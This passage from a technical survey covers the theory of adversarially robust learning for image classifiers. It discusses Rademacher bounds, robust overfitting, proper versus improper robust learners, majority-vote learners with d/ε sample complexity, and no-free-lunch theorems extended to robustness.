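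Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, applied the classical bound to the robust loss. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

robust loss on P ≤ robust loss on the training set + 2B × Rad(robust losses) + 3B × √(log(2/δ) / 2n).

With B = 1 and a complexity of 1/2, the second term is already 1 and the bound is vacuous.

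For linear classifiers they found the complexity up to a constant factor. Let w be the weights, and require the Euclidean length of w to be at most W. As before, the best attack on a linear classifier lowers its score on the correct side by r × (|w₁| + … + |w_D|). Write Rad for the complexity of the scores without an attacker and Rad_U for their complexity under attack. Then, for some constant c between 0 and 1,

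max( Rad, c × rW√(D/n) ) ≤ Rad_U ≤ Rad + rW√(D/n).

To pass from scores to losses, one multiplies the upper bound by the steepest slope of the loss function.

The extra term in the bound depends on the input dimension through the sum of absolute weights. The attacker subtracts the same amount, r(|w₁| + … + |w_D|), from every training example's score. The Rademacher average multiplies this amount by the sum of the random signs, which is typically about √n in size, and divides by n, which leaves r(|w₁| + … + |w_D|)/√n. For a weight vector of Euclidean length W, the sum of absolute weights can be as large as W√D when all the weights are equally large, as they are in the averaging classifier from the previous section. If one limits the sum of absolute weights to W instead, the extra term is at most rW/√n, which does not depend on the dimension.

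How much this matters depends on the data. The ordinary complexity has no explicit factor of D, but it depends on the Euclidean length of the inputs, which for images also grows like √D. If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a typical size of 0.5, the ordinary complexity is between about 20W/√n and 28W/√n. An attack with r = 8/255 adds at most 1.7W/√n. The attack therefore raises the complexity of linear classifiers on such images by less than a tenth, even though D is 3,072.

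Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension using images of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 examples with 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels each, and the gap between robust training and test error grew with the number of pixels. They rescaled the images to keep their Euclidean length the same, which is a fair test of the formula. But this rescaling roughly halved the pixel values with each fourfold increase in pixels while r stayed fixed, so the attack became stronger relative to the image. In further tests, penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values reduced the gap for both linear classifiers and a four-layer network.

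For deep networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound that also contains a term r√(D/n). Useful upper bounds are harder to obtain because the robust loss requires a maximum over U(x) that nobody can compute efficiently. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a surrogate, a computable quantity that is never smaller than the robust loss. The resulting bound on robust test error depends on the surrogate's value on the training set, which may be large even when robust training error is small. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that such results cannot bound the gap between robust training and test error. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the bounds available by then as too loose, and vacuous in many settings. Another approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which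 limits how far an attack can move its output.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling or at least does not rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust test error can rise as training continues. On CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, it dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through a run of 200 passes over the data. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of the run, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

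| Dataset | r | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of an already robust network, and the final one fluctuated by about nine points.

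Standard test error on CIFAR-10 fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so monitoring only unaltered pictures would not have revealed the problem. Rice and colleagues used the same kind of attack in training and testing, and the networks withstood it on the training pictures but not on new ones. The networks had therefore not merely adapted to a weak attack, as in the one-step training described earlier.

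The simplest remedy was to stop training early. When 1,000 training images were set aside to decide when to stop, a smaller network reached 46.9% robust error, close to the 46.7% it achieved at its best point in training. Early stopping also accounted for much of the field's apparent progress at the time. TRADES, a training method that balances standard and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 42.3% in the same evaluation.

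These error rates are now out of date, since the best model in Bunzel's survey has a robust error below 25%. The gap between training and test performance was more persistent. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* reports that after improvements in 2020 and 2021, robust accuracy was still around 80% in training and 60% in testing.

### Whether uniform convergence explains the overfitting

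In one sense, the data show that uniform convergence fails. Yin and colleagues cite an adversarially trained residual network with about 96% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and 47% on the test set. Uniform convergence must hold for every network in the class, including this one, so with 50,000 training examples ε must be at least about 0.49.

Uniform convergence fails for ordinary training as well as adversarial training. Networks trained on random labels have a gap of 90 points between training and test accuracy, yet the same architectures generalize well when trained on true labels. Because the failure occurs in both ordinary and adversarial training, it can't explain why only adversarial training overfits so badly.

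A bound on the whole class is also hard to reconcile with how robust error changes during training. The network with the lowest robust error, 43.2%, and the final network, with 51.4%, have the same architecture and saw the same data, so a VC bound allows both the same generalization gap. Capacity does not predict the error either. A bound based on the number of parameters gets worse with width, but when Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their network, its lowest robust error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%, although the wider network still overfitted.

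A bound based on weight sizes could in principle do better, because the weights change during training. Rice and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 provide a partial test, because they included several strengths of the penalty on absolute weights suggested by Yin and colleagues' theory. The best strength ended at 53.0% robust error, well above the 46.9% from early stopping. Strong penalties closed the gap between training and test error completely, consistent with the theory, but only by making both errors high.

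Fitting the training set perfectly is not necessarily harmful. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that there are large networks with almost no robust training error and good robust test error, provided that the data are of good quality, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are suitably limited. The proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that adversarial training would find them. In the grid example, too, good and bad classifiers both fit the training data perfectly, and the outcome depends on which one the algorithm picks.

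Montasser (2026) takes the observed overfitting as a sign that adversarial training and uniform convergence may not be enough for provable robustness. For some classes of VC dimension 1, the robust error of a single RERM classifier provably does not go to zero however much data it has, even though a perfect robust classifier exists. A majority vote over several such classifiers fixes this. However, these classes were constructed to make a single RERM classifier fail, and the theorem does not show that image networks overfit for the same reason.

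## How many samples robust learning of a VC class needs

The bounds on the robust loss depend on the attacker, through the adversarial VC dimension A, the number k of allowed alterations or the radius r, whereas the classical bounds depend only on the class, through d. Papers published between 2019 and 2026 showed that a finite d is also enough for robust learning, with the same number of examples as classical learning up to a constant factor. But the learner has to be improper, and it may have to solve the RERM problem many times.

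### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

In the grid example, RERM can fail, but other proper learners succeed. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro built a class on which every proper learner fails. Here is their construction for a learner with n = 100 examples.

Suppose 300 inputs all have the true label + and are so far apart that their perturbation sets (balls of radius r) do not overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs + everywhere except at 100 points, one in each of 100 perturbation sets. None of these points is one of the 300 inputs. The class has one classifier for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers share an exceptional point. Every classifier is therefore right on all 300 unaltered inputs but fails under attack on exactly 100 of them.

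This class has VC dimension 1. At most one of its classifiers outputs − at any given point, but shattering two points requires two classifiers that output − on the first point, one that also outputs − on the second and one that outputs + on the second.

Now let P be uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs, with the choice of 200 hidden from the learner. One classifier has all its private points near the 100 inputs that never occur, so its robust error is zero and the problem is realizable. After 100 examples, the learner has seen at most 100 different inputs. At least 200 are left, and at least half of those can occur under P. A proper learner must output a classifier that fails on 100 inputs. Even if it places all these failures on unseen inputs, each has at least a one-half chance of falling on an input that can occur under P. On average, at least 50 of the 200 inputs are therefore vulnerable,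 so the expected robust error is at least 25%. In general, for every n and every proper learner, some distribution of this kind leads to a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

A learner with many more than 100 examples could solve this problem. To cover every sample size, the proof combines the constructions for all n into one class. Classifiers built for one n output − on the inputs built for every other n, so they are useless there. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, and no proper learner can learn it robustly with any amount of data.

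An improper learner could output the classifier that predicts + everywhere, which has zero robust error on all of these distributions but is not in the class. The attack in this example is an ordinary one, with a ball around each input, but the classifiers are strange because their − regions consist of isolated points. The paper leaves open whether any realistic class of neural networks has such a gap between proper and improper learning.

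### The first improper learner and the dual VC dimension

The same three authors proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets are. In the realizable case, their learner goes through four steps:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training data of a certain size, proportional to d. This produces a finite but huge collection of classifiers.
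2. Consider all allowed alterations of all training inputs. There may be infinitely many, but if every classifier in the collection is right or wrong on two of them alike, one can stand in for the other. This leaves a finite list.
3. Run boosting on the list. Boosting picks classifiers one after another and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. Classical VC theory ensures that the collection always contains a classifier that is right on two thirds of the list by weight. In the end, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point on the list.
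4. Draw a random selection of the chosen classifiers, of a size proportional to the dual VC dimension d*. Their majority vote can still be right everywhere on the list, and the learner outputs such a vote.

The vote has no robust errors on the training set. It also depends on only about d × d* of the training examples, because each voter comes from a subset of size about d, and this is what prevents overfitting. Suppose we build a classifier from m of the n examples, chosen in advance. The other n − m examples are then a fresh test, and a classifier with robust error above ε passes all of it with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^(n−m). There are at most n^m ways to choose the m examples. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that someone can build in this way and that passes the test has a robust error of at most

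(m ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − m).

With m proportional to d × d*, the sample complexity is about d × d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. A reduction to the realizable case gives about d × d*/ε² in the agnostic case.

The dual VC dimension d* is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. Two half-planes can produce all four patterns, because their boundary lines can cut the plane into four regions. Three half-planes would need eight regions, but three lines make at most seven. Half-planes therefore have d* = 2, while their VC dimension is d = 3. Half-spaces in D dimensions have d* = D.

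d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach this bound. If d* were larger, there would be 2^(d+1) classifiers for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. We could give each classifier a different binary string of d + 1 digits. For each digit position, some input would then get the label + from exactly those classifiers whose string has a 1 there. The class would shatter these d + 1 inputs, which contradicts the definition of d.

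The 2019 bound can therefore be exponential in d. With d = 10, d* may be 2,047, and the bound is then about 2,000 times the classical one before counting the logarithms. The number of RERM runs was also very large, on the order of n^d. The 2019 paper asked whether the dependence on d could be linear, and suggested that practitioners look at bagging, a method that trains classifiers on random subsamples and lets them vote. Both ideas turned out well seven years later.

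### An optimal learner on an infinite graph

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose the attacker can turn any input into any other. Every classifier that isn't constant then fails on every input, so only "always +" and "always −" are worth considering. In the realizable case, the learner needs only one example to choose between them, even if the class contains all possible classifiers and d is infinite.

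Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, looked for the quantity that determines how many examples a given class needs against a given attacker. They used a graph in which each node is a set of n labelled examples that some classifier in H fits without a robust error. An edge joins two nodes if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels but can both be altered into the same input z. A learner trained on the shared examples and then given z cannot tell which of the two inputs the attacker started from, so any label it gives is wrong for one of the two nodes.

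A learner that fixes all such answers in advance directs every edge towards the node for which its answer is right. Suppose we leave out each of a node's examples in turn, train on the rest and test on the example left out. The learner makes a robust error whenever at least one edge belonging to the left-out example points away from the node. The best strategy is to choose directions that keep the number of these errors small at every node. Montasser and colleagues proved that, given 2n − 1 examples, the worst-case expected robust error of a learner using this strategy is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples.

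The graph also gives a dimension that is finite exactly when the class is robustly learnable and determines the sample complexity up to logarithmic factors. But the graph can have infinitely many nodes and edges, as *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out, so it does not give an algorithm that could be run. It was also unclear how large the new dimension could be for a class of VC dimension d. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that it is at most a constant times d, but the best proven bound was still about d × d*.

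### Learning with tolerance

Another line of work avoided the exponential bound by relaxing the goal. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022), the attacker can still move inputs by r, but the learner only has to compete with the best robust error in H at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. With γ = 0.1 and r = 8/255, for example, the learner is compared with the classifier in H that does best against changes of up to 8.8/255. This benchmark is easier to meet because a stronger attack cannot lower the best classifier's error.

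For inputs in D dimensions, the paper's agnostic bound is about

d × D × log(1 + 1/γ) / ε²

up to logarithmic factors, which is linear in d. The term D log(1 + 1/γ) resembles the log k in the bound for attackers with k options. A ball of radius r contains infinitely many points, but a number of small balls of radius γr that is exponential in D covers it, and the tolerance makes up for the difference between a point and its small ball. The gain is limited in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, D log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400 for γ = 0.1.

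The paper also gave a guarantee for a popular method that perturbs inputs at random and smooths the predictions, but the number of examples in that guarantee grows like (1 + 1/γ) to a power proportional to D. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) showed that a variant of RERM works with about d × D/ε² examples for classes that satisfy a regularity condition, including linear classifiers. However, Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2025 result that for some classes of VC dimension 1, no proper learner succeeds even with tolerance.

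### Why a vote can succeed when every voter fails

In August 2026, Montasser removed the exponential factor without any tolerance. The learner repeatedly picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. Its output is the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. In the realizable case, about

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

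examples are enough for every perturbation set, up to a constant factor. This also proves the 2022 conjecture. It removes the factor D log(1 + 1/γ) from the realizable bounds with tolerance, and the factor log k from the bound for attackers with k options.

Voting helps even though each voter is an RERM classifier and may be no more robust than the ones that fail in the 2019 construction. Suppose that five classifiers each mislabel one alteration of an input x, and that each mislabels a different one. An attacker can fool any one of them on x, but at least four of the five are right at any given alteration, so the majority vote is always correct.

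Let h_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S. For a single classifier, the relevant quantity at x is

the average over S of [ the maximum over z in U(x) of the error of h_S at z ],

where the error is 0 or 1. For the vote it is

the maximum over z in U(x) of [ the average over S of the error of h_S at z ].

In the first expression, the attacker chooses z after seeing the classifier, whereas in the second, one z has to work against many classifiers at once. The first can stay large on typical inputs no matter how many examples there are, but the second, averaged over x, falls like d/n up to a logarithmic factor.

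To prove this, Montasser considers an attacker who must commit to one alteration φ(x) of every input x before training. Against this attacker, robust learning becomes ordinary learning with φ(x) in place of x. The VC dimension is still at most d, and RERM classifiers make no mistakes on the altered training inputs, so classical theory limits their average error to about d/n. This bound does not cover an attacker who studies one particular classifier first. It does cover the alteration that fools the largest share of the classifiers, because that alteration depends only on P and the RERM rule, not on any one sample, so an attacker could choose it before training. The rest of the proof transfers this argument from fresh samples to resamples of a single training set.

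### Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof

In a September 2026 paper, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate with a slightly different vote and a proof that uses little beyond counting. Their learner flips a coin to keep or drop each training example, then runs RERM on the examples it keeps. The ideal version runs RERM on each of the 2ⁿ subsets A of the n examples and takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers h_A. The proof below covers the realizable case, where RERM makes no robust error on its training examples.

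For each i, we remove the i-th example, form the vote from the other n − 1, and check whether it labels every alteration of xᵢ correctly. Let q be the number of examples for which it does not. For each of these, we fix one alteration zᵢ that the vote labels incorrectly, called a witness. The claim is that q is at most 60d for every training set, however large.

For each of the q examples, the vote without it uses the 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets that omit it, and this vote is wrong at zᵢ. So at least half of those subsets, or at least a quarter of all subsets, produce classifiers that are wrong at zᵢ. On average over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q witnesses.

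Let g be the share of subsets whose classifier is wrong on at least q/5 of the witnesses. These classifiers are wrong on at most q witnesses each, and the others on fewer than q/5. Comparing averages gives

q/4 ≤ g × q + (1 − g) × q/5,

and therefore g ≥ 1/16.

Few subsets A produce a classifier h_A that is wrong on a particular set of q/5 or more witnesses. If h_A is wrong at zᵢ, then A cannot contain the i-th example, because RERM would have made h_A correct on every alteration of xᵢ. A must therefore omit every example whose witness is in the set. If a fair coin flip decides whether each example is in A, this happens with probability at most 2^(−q/5).

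The witnesses are q fixed points, so by Sauer's lemma the classifiers in H can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on them (if q is at least d). Adding up over all patterns with at least q/5 errors gives

g ≤ (eq/d)^d × 2^(−q/5).

**Putting the two together.** Since g is at least 1/16, it follows that

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 × (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q is large enough. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1. The gap widens as q grows, so q must be less than 60d.

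In a random sample, every example is equally likely to be the one left out, and testing on it is the same as testing on a fresh input. A vote trained on n − 1 examples therefore has an expected robust error of at most 60d/n. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri train such a vote on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, then take the majority of these votes.

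This proof uses the perturbation sets only through the witnesses, one alteration of each example, so it does not matter whether U(x) has two elements or infinitely many. Uniform convergence, in contrast, requires control over all patterns of robust success and failure.

Half-spaces in 10,000 dimensions have d = 10,001, so the bound guarantees an expected robust error of 1% with 60 × 10,001/0.01, or about 60 million, examples. The constant comes from a proof designed to be short, and the true requirement may be much lower. For half-spaces on CIFAR-10 pixels, the 50,000 training images give a vacuous bound of 60d/n ≈ 3.7. With that many images, the bound falls below 1 only if d is below 833, and d for large networks is many thousands of times larger. For half-spaces and attacks limited by distance, the result of Cullina and colleagues already implied that a single RERM classifier suffices.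 The vote extends the guarantee to all attackers and all classes of finite VC dimension.

### When no classifier in the class is perfect

In the agnostic case the second counting step fails, because an RERM classifier can misclassify examples it was trained on. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore record the share of classifiers that vote + at each input, rather than only the majority vote. They average this share over votes from several initial segments of the data, then use the last third of the training set to choose the threshold above which the output is +.

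Their analysis compares errors on kept and omitted examples. On the kept half, each RERM classifier does at least as well as the best classifier for the whole training set. A coin flip decides which examples are kept, so the difference between omitted and kept errors is a sum with random signs. Rademacher complexity measures exactly such sums, and at fixed witnesses it keeps this one to the order of √(dn). If R* is the lowest robust error in H, the final bound is

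R(h) ≤ R* + C × [ √(R* × (d + log(1/δ)) / n) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n ],

where C is a constant. If R* is zero, only the last term remains and the sample complexity is of order d/ε. Otherwise it is at most of order d/ε². Leaving out constants and the log(1/δ) term, coming within 0.01 of the best classifier takes about 100d examples if R* = 0 and about 2,500d if R* = 0.25.

| Result | Realizable case | Agnostic case | Method |
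|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | d × d*/ε, up to logarithms | d × d*/ε², up to logarithms | Boosting |
| August 2026 | d/ε | d/ε², up to logarithms | Vote over bootstrap samples |
| September 2026 | d/ε | d/ε² | Vote over random half-samples |

No learner can improve on the bound in the last row by more than a constant factor for all attackers, because the attackers include one who cannot change anything, and the classical lower bounds apply in that case.

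Hanneke and Shaeiri also describe when a proper learner is good enough. Suppose there is a number s such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from H, some single classifier in H agrees with the majority vote wherever less than a fraction 1/s of the collection dissents. That classifier can replace the vote, and about s × d × log s/ε examples suffice in the realizable case. The class from 2019 has no such s. In a large collection of the classifiers built for one n, the majority outputs + near all of the inputs, but each candidate replacement has points where it alone outputs −.

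### The number of RERM runs

Running RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets is infeasible. Both 2026 papers show that a random selection of subsets is enough, and that the number needed is of order d* plus a logarithmic term. The attacker looks for the input where the selected voters do worst, so the selection has to reflect the full vote at every input simultaneously. This is uniform convergence with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, which is why the bound depends on the dual VC dimension d*. For half-spaces in 10,000 dimensions, this means on the order of 10,000 runs, each on tens of millions of training examples. The runs don't depend on each other, so they can be done in parallel, unlike the boosting steps in the 2019 method.

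For standard error, a vote among three ERM classifiers is optimal, according to work that Montasser cites. Montasser proved that no fixed number of RERM classifiers is enough for robust error in general. For every d and n, there are classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls to RERM has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3. Avoiding this takes at least three calls for d = 1 and at least 2,097,151 for d = 20.

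The case d = 1 shows the idea. The class contains a very large number of classifiers. Each input in the relevant part of the input space has a default label, and at most one classifier gives it the opposite label. Suppose the learner has called RERM twice and received classifiers 1 and 2. Then there are two inputs, a and b, with these labels:

| Input | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | All other classifiers |
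|---|---|---|---|
| a | − | + | + |
| b | − | + | − |

The class is so large that the perfect classifier is almost certainly among the others, so the correct label is + for a and − for b. But each of the two classifiers the learner received gives a and b the same label, so no vote or other combination of them can distinguish the inputs. The construction also shuffles the inputs at random, so the learner cannot infer the labels from the inputs' names and is wrong about half the time. For larger d, at most 2^d − 1 classifiers may deviate from an input's default label. Any set of fewer than d* classifiers can be split into two groups of at most 2^d − 1 each, so there is always a pair of inputs like a and b.

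More data does not help, because for every n some class is large enough to make the perfect classifier hard to find. However, the lower bound assumes that the learner knows the class only through the classifiers that RERM returns. A learner that exploits the structure of a particular class might need fewer runs. Montasser also notes that for many natural classes, including networks with threshold units, d* is at most a polynomial in d, so the exponential dependence on d is a worst case.

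### What "no additional statistical cost" assumes

Hanneke and Shaeiri summarize their result as robustness having "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". This compares the worst case over all distributions for robust learning with the worst case for standard learning. On a particular distribution, robust learning can require far more data than standard learning, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for Gaussian classes. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem applies only to problems with two labels and depends on three further assumptions.

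The learner has to know the perturbation sets, though the bagging learners need them only for the inputs in their sample. The guarantee covers only the alterations in U, so a vote trained against small pixel changes has no guarantee against rotations or stickers. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* calls this focus on one type of perturbation a major drawback of the standard framework, because a real learner cannot know what the attacker will do.

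For classes of infinite VC dimension, knowing U only at the training inputs can be too little. Montasser and colleagues give an example with many separate groups of three points, where every classifier labels the top point + and the bottom point − but can give the middle point either label. In each group, U lets the attacker move only one of the two outer points to the middle. A learner that knows all of U can label every middle point correctly without any data. A learner that knows U only at its training inputs, such as adversarial training, has to guess in every group it has not seen.

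The benchmark is the best robust error within the class, which may be high. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the most robust classifier has 70% accuracy under attack, so a learner could meet the theorem's guarantee and still be wrong on 30% of attacked inputs. "No additional cost" refers to the number of examples needed to approach the benchmark and does not mean that robust accuracy can be as high as standard accuracy.

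Finally, the learner has to solve RERM exactly, because the second counting step requires a classifier trained on an example to be right on every alteration of it. Adversarial training does not guarantee this for neural networks, since it only approximates RERM. If it leaves undetected errors near a network's own training images, different voters may share them, and the proof no longer limits how often the vote is wrong. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote over adversarially trained networks would improve robust generalization or reduce robust overfitting in practice.

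## The no-free-lunch theorem and its versions for robustness

The rates d/ε and d/ε² apply to classes of finite VC dimension. If the true function could be anything, d is infinite or far larger than any realistic sample, and by the no-free-lunch theorem every learner then fails on some problem. Two later theorems extend the argument to robust learning. They seem at first to contradict the finding that robust learning needs no more data than standard learning.

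### The textbook theorem

Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, states the theorem for any class H whose VC dimension is at least 2n. For every learner that receives n examples, there is a distribution P such that

- some classifier in H has zero error;
- with probability at least 1/7, the learner's output has an error of at least 1/8.

If H contains all functions, the condition only means that there are at least 2n possible inputs, so the sample covers at most half of them.

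The proof for n = 100 uses 200 equally likely inputs that H shatters, each labeled by a coin flip. Because H shatters these inputs, it contains a perfect classifier for every labeling. The training set contains at most 100 distinct inputs, so a random test input is missing from it with probability at least 1/2. The label of a missing input is independent of the training set, so any prediction for it is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over all 2^200 labelings, the learner's expected error is therefore at least 1/4.

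At least one labelling must then have an expected error of 1/4 or more. Fix that labelling, and let q be the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the learner's error is at least 1/8. Since the error never exceeds 1,

1/4 ≤ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/8,

which gives q ≥ 1/7. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized the textbook theorem so that a computer can check it.

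The bad labelling depends on the learner, and a different learner that always outputs that labelling would make no mistakes on it. The bad distribution also depends on the sample size n, so a given learner may succeed on each distribution with enough samples. But if H has infinite VC dimension, no single sample size is enough for all distributions.

A variant for larger samples uses a distribution that puts probability 1 − (d − 1)/(4n) on one of d shattered inputs and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A sample of size n then often misses at least half of the rare inputs, and the learner's error exceeds (d − 1)/(32n) with probability above 1/100. Up to constants, this is the d/ε lower bound on sample size for the realizable case. For half-spaces on CIFAR-10 pixels and 50,000 images, the lower bound on the error is only 0.19%, so the theorem is a serious obstacle only when d is comparable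 to n or larger.

### Wolpert's average over all problems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, averaged error over all possible target functions, giving each the same weight and counting only errors on inputs outside the training set. Every learner then has an expected error of exactly 1/2.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the no-free-lunch theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds, each either tasty or not. Suppose the learner has tried six kinds. The other two can be labeled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labeling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Its average error on the untried kinds over the four labelings is therefore 1/2, whether the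 learner is sensible or absurd.

Cross-validation, for example, is the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. It trains each algorithm on part of the data and picks the one that does best on the rest. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one that does worst. By Wolpert's theorem, if one weights targets by how much the two methods differ in performance, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many targets as it loses.

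Wolpert also concluded that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together make a low error outside the training set probable. This is consistent with VC theory, because Wolpert's probability is conditional on the low training error and the one in the VC bound is not. When the labels are coin flips, uniform convergence keeps both the training error and the true error of every classifier in H close to 1/2, except with a small failure probability δ. By Sauer's lemma, the chance that some half-plane fits 100 random labels is below 1 in 10^24. Wolpert's conclusion is about that rare case, in which the remaining labels are still coin flips. VC theory includes this case in δ.

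### Whether real problems resemble random labelings

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that a uniform distribution over targets amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the labels a learner has seen then carry no information about the unseen ones. They also point out that ERM takes a class H as input in addition to the data, and that its guarantee is relative to that class. One can therefore prefer ERM to a method that maximizes training error without claiming that either works on every problem.

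Goldblum and colleagues tested the uniform assumption against data using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Storing the ten-way labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without compression takes about 166,000 bits. If the labels were random, the chance of saving even 100 bits would be at most 2^−99, because there are far fewer short programs than possible labelings. But a trained network can be used to compress the labels. Anyone who has the images can recover the labels from the compressed network and a set of corrections for the labels it predicts poorly. With convolutional networks, the standard type for images, they compressed the CIFAR-10 labels enough to reject the uniform assumption with extremely high confidence. They found the same on most of the tabular datasets they tried.

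They also proved the converse, that on random labels no classifier of limited description length can do appreciably better than guessing once the dataset is large enough. They argue that real problems share low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward it. They rearranged data about advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images, and convolutional networks still generalized provably well.

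In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) had already answered an earlier argument of this type. Wolpert writes that the uniform distribution is a tool for comparing algorithms, and nobody has to believe that real problems follow it. Knowing only that they don't follow it does not show which algorithm to use, because the same result holds when one averages over all possible distributions of targets. An argument from short programs assumes a distribution that favours short programs, which is consistent with the theorem. Goldblum and colleagues go further by measuring the compressibility of actual labels, but the mathematics does not guarantee that the next problem will also be compressible.

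VC theory cannot supply that guarantee either. Sutherland notes that flipping every classifier's output on any fixed set of inputs leaves the VC dimension of the class unchanged. In this theory, half-planes are therefore as easy to learn as half-planes scrambled by an arbitrary pattern. We have to learn from experience which of the two classes contains a good classifier.

### "No Free Robustness"

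A problem on which a learner does badly is different from an altered input on which a trained model fails, as Goldblum and colleagues remark. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, connected the two. For every sample size n, they constructed a family of two-label problems with these properties:

- every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy;
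- one learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy on every problem in the family;
- the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm, averaged over the family, is below 51%.

Each input has D = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. The first D − 1 are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so they form a random corner of a hypercube. A function φ labels every corner +1 or −1, and the family contains one problem for each possible φ. The last coordinate is r times the label, where r is less than 1 and is the largest Euclidean distance the attacker can move an input.

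The robust classifier ignores the last coordinate, rounds each of the others to +1 or −1, and looks up φ at the resulting corner. A move shorter than 1 cannot change the sign of any of these coordinates, so the classifier is always right. The linear classifier outputs the sign of the last coordinate. It has perfect standard accuracy for every φ and needs no training data.

For the third property, consider an attacker who always sets the last coordinate to zero. This is a move of exactly r, and it leaves only the corner as evidence. If the corner did not occur in the training set, its label is a coin flip, as in the textbook proof. The n training examples cover at most n of the 2^(D−1) corners, so the average robust error is at least

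½ × (1 − n / 2^(D−1)).

With n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, log₂ n is about 15.6 and D = 23. There are 4,194,304 corners, and the sample covers at most 1.2% of them. The average robust error is therefore at least 49.4%, so the average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. To reach 99%, a learner would have to see about 98% of the corners, which requires about 16 million examples. Each additional dimension doubles the number of examples required.

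Prach and Lampert also proved that a number of examples exponential in D is always enough if the coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier withstands every change of up to m per coordinate. Two inputs with different labels are then at least 2m apart. About (1/m)^D boxes of side m cover the input space. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, at least 99% of new inputs land in a box that already holds a training example. If an attacker moves such an input by less than m/2, it stays within 3m/2 of that example and farther than 3m/2 from every example with another label. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example therefore still labels the input correctly. On CIFAR-10 with an attack of r = 8/255, this argument requires m = 16/255 and about 10^3,700 images.

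The evidence that real labels are compressible does not rule out a problem like the hypercube. The hypercube's labels are extremely compressible given the unaltered inputs, because a program only has to read the sign of one coordinate. Without that coordinate, a typical φ takes half a megabyte to write down. A short rule that uses only the features an attacker cannot erase would make robust learning easy. Prach and Lampert's average gives every φ the same weight, as Wolpert's does, but a learner that favours short programs could do far better if φ were simple.

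### The hypercube compared with CIFAR-10

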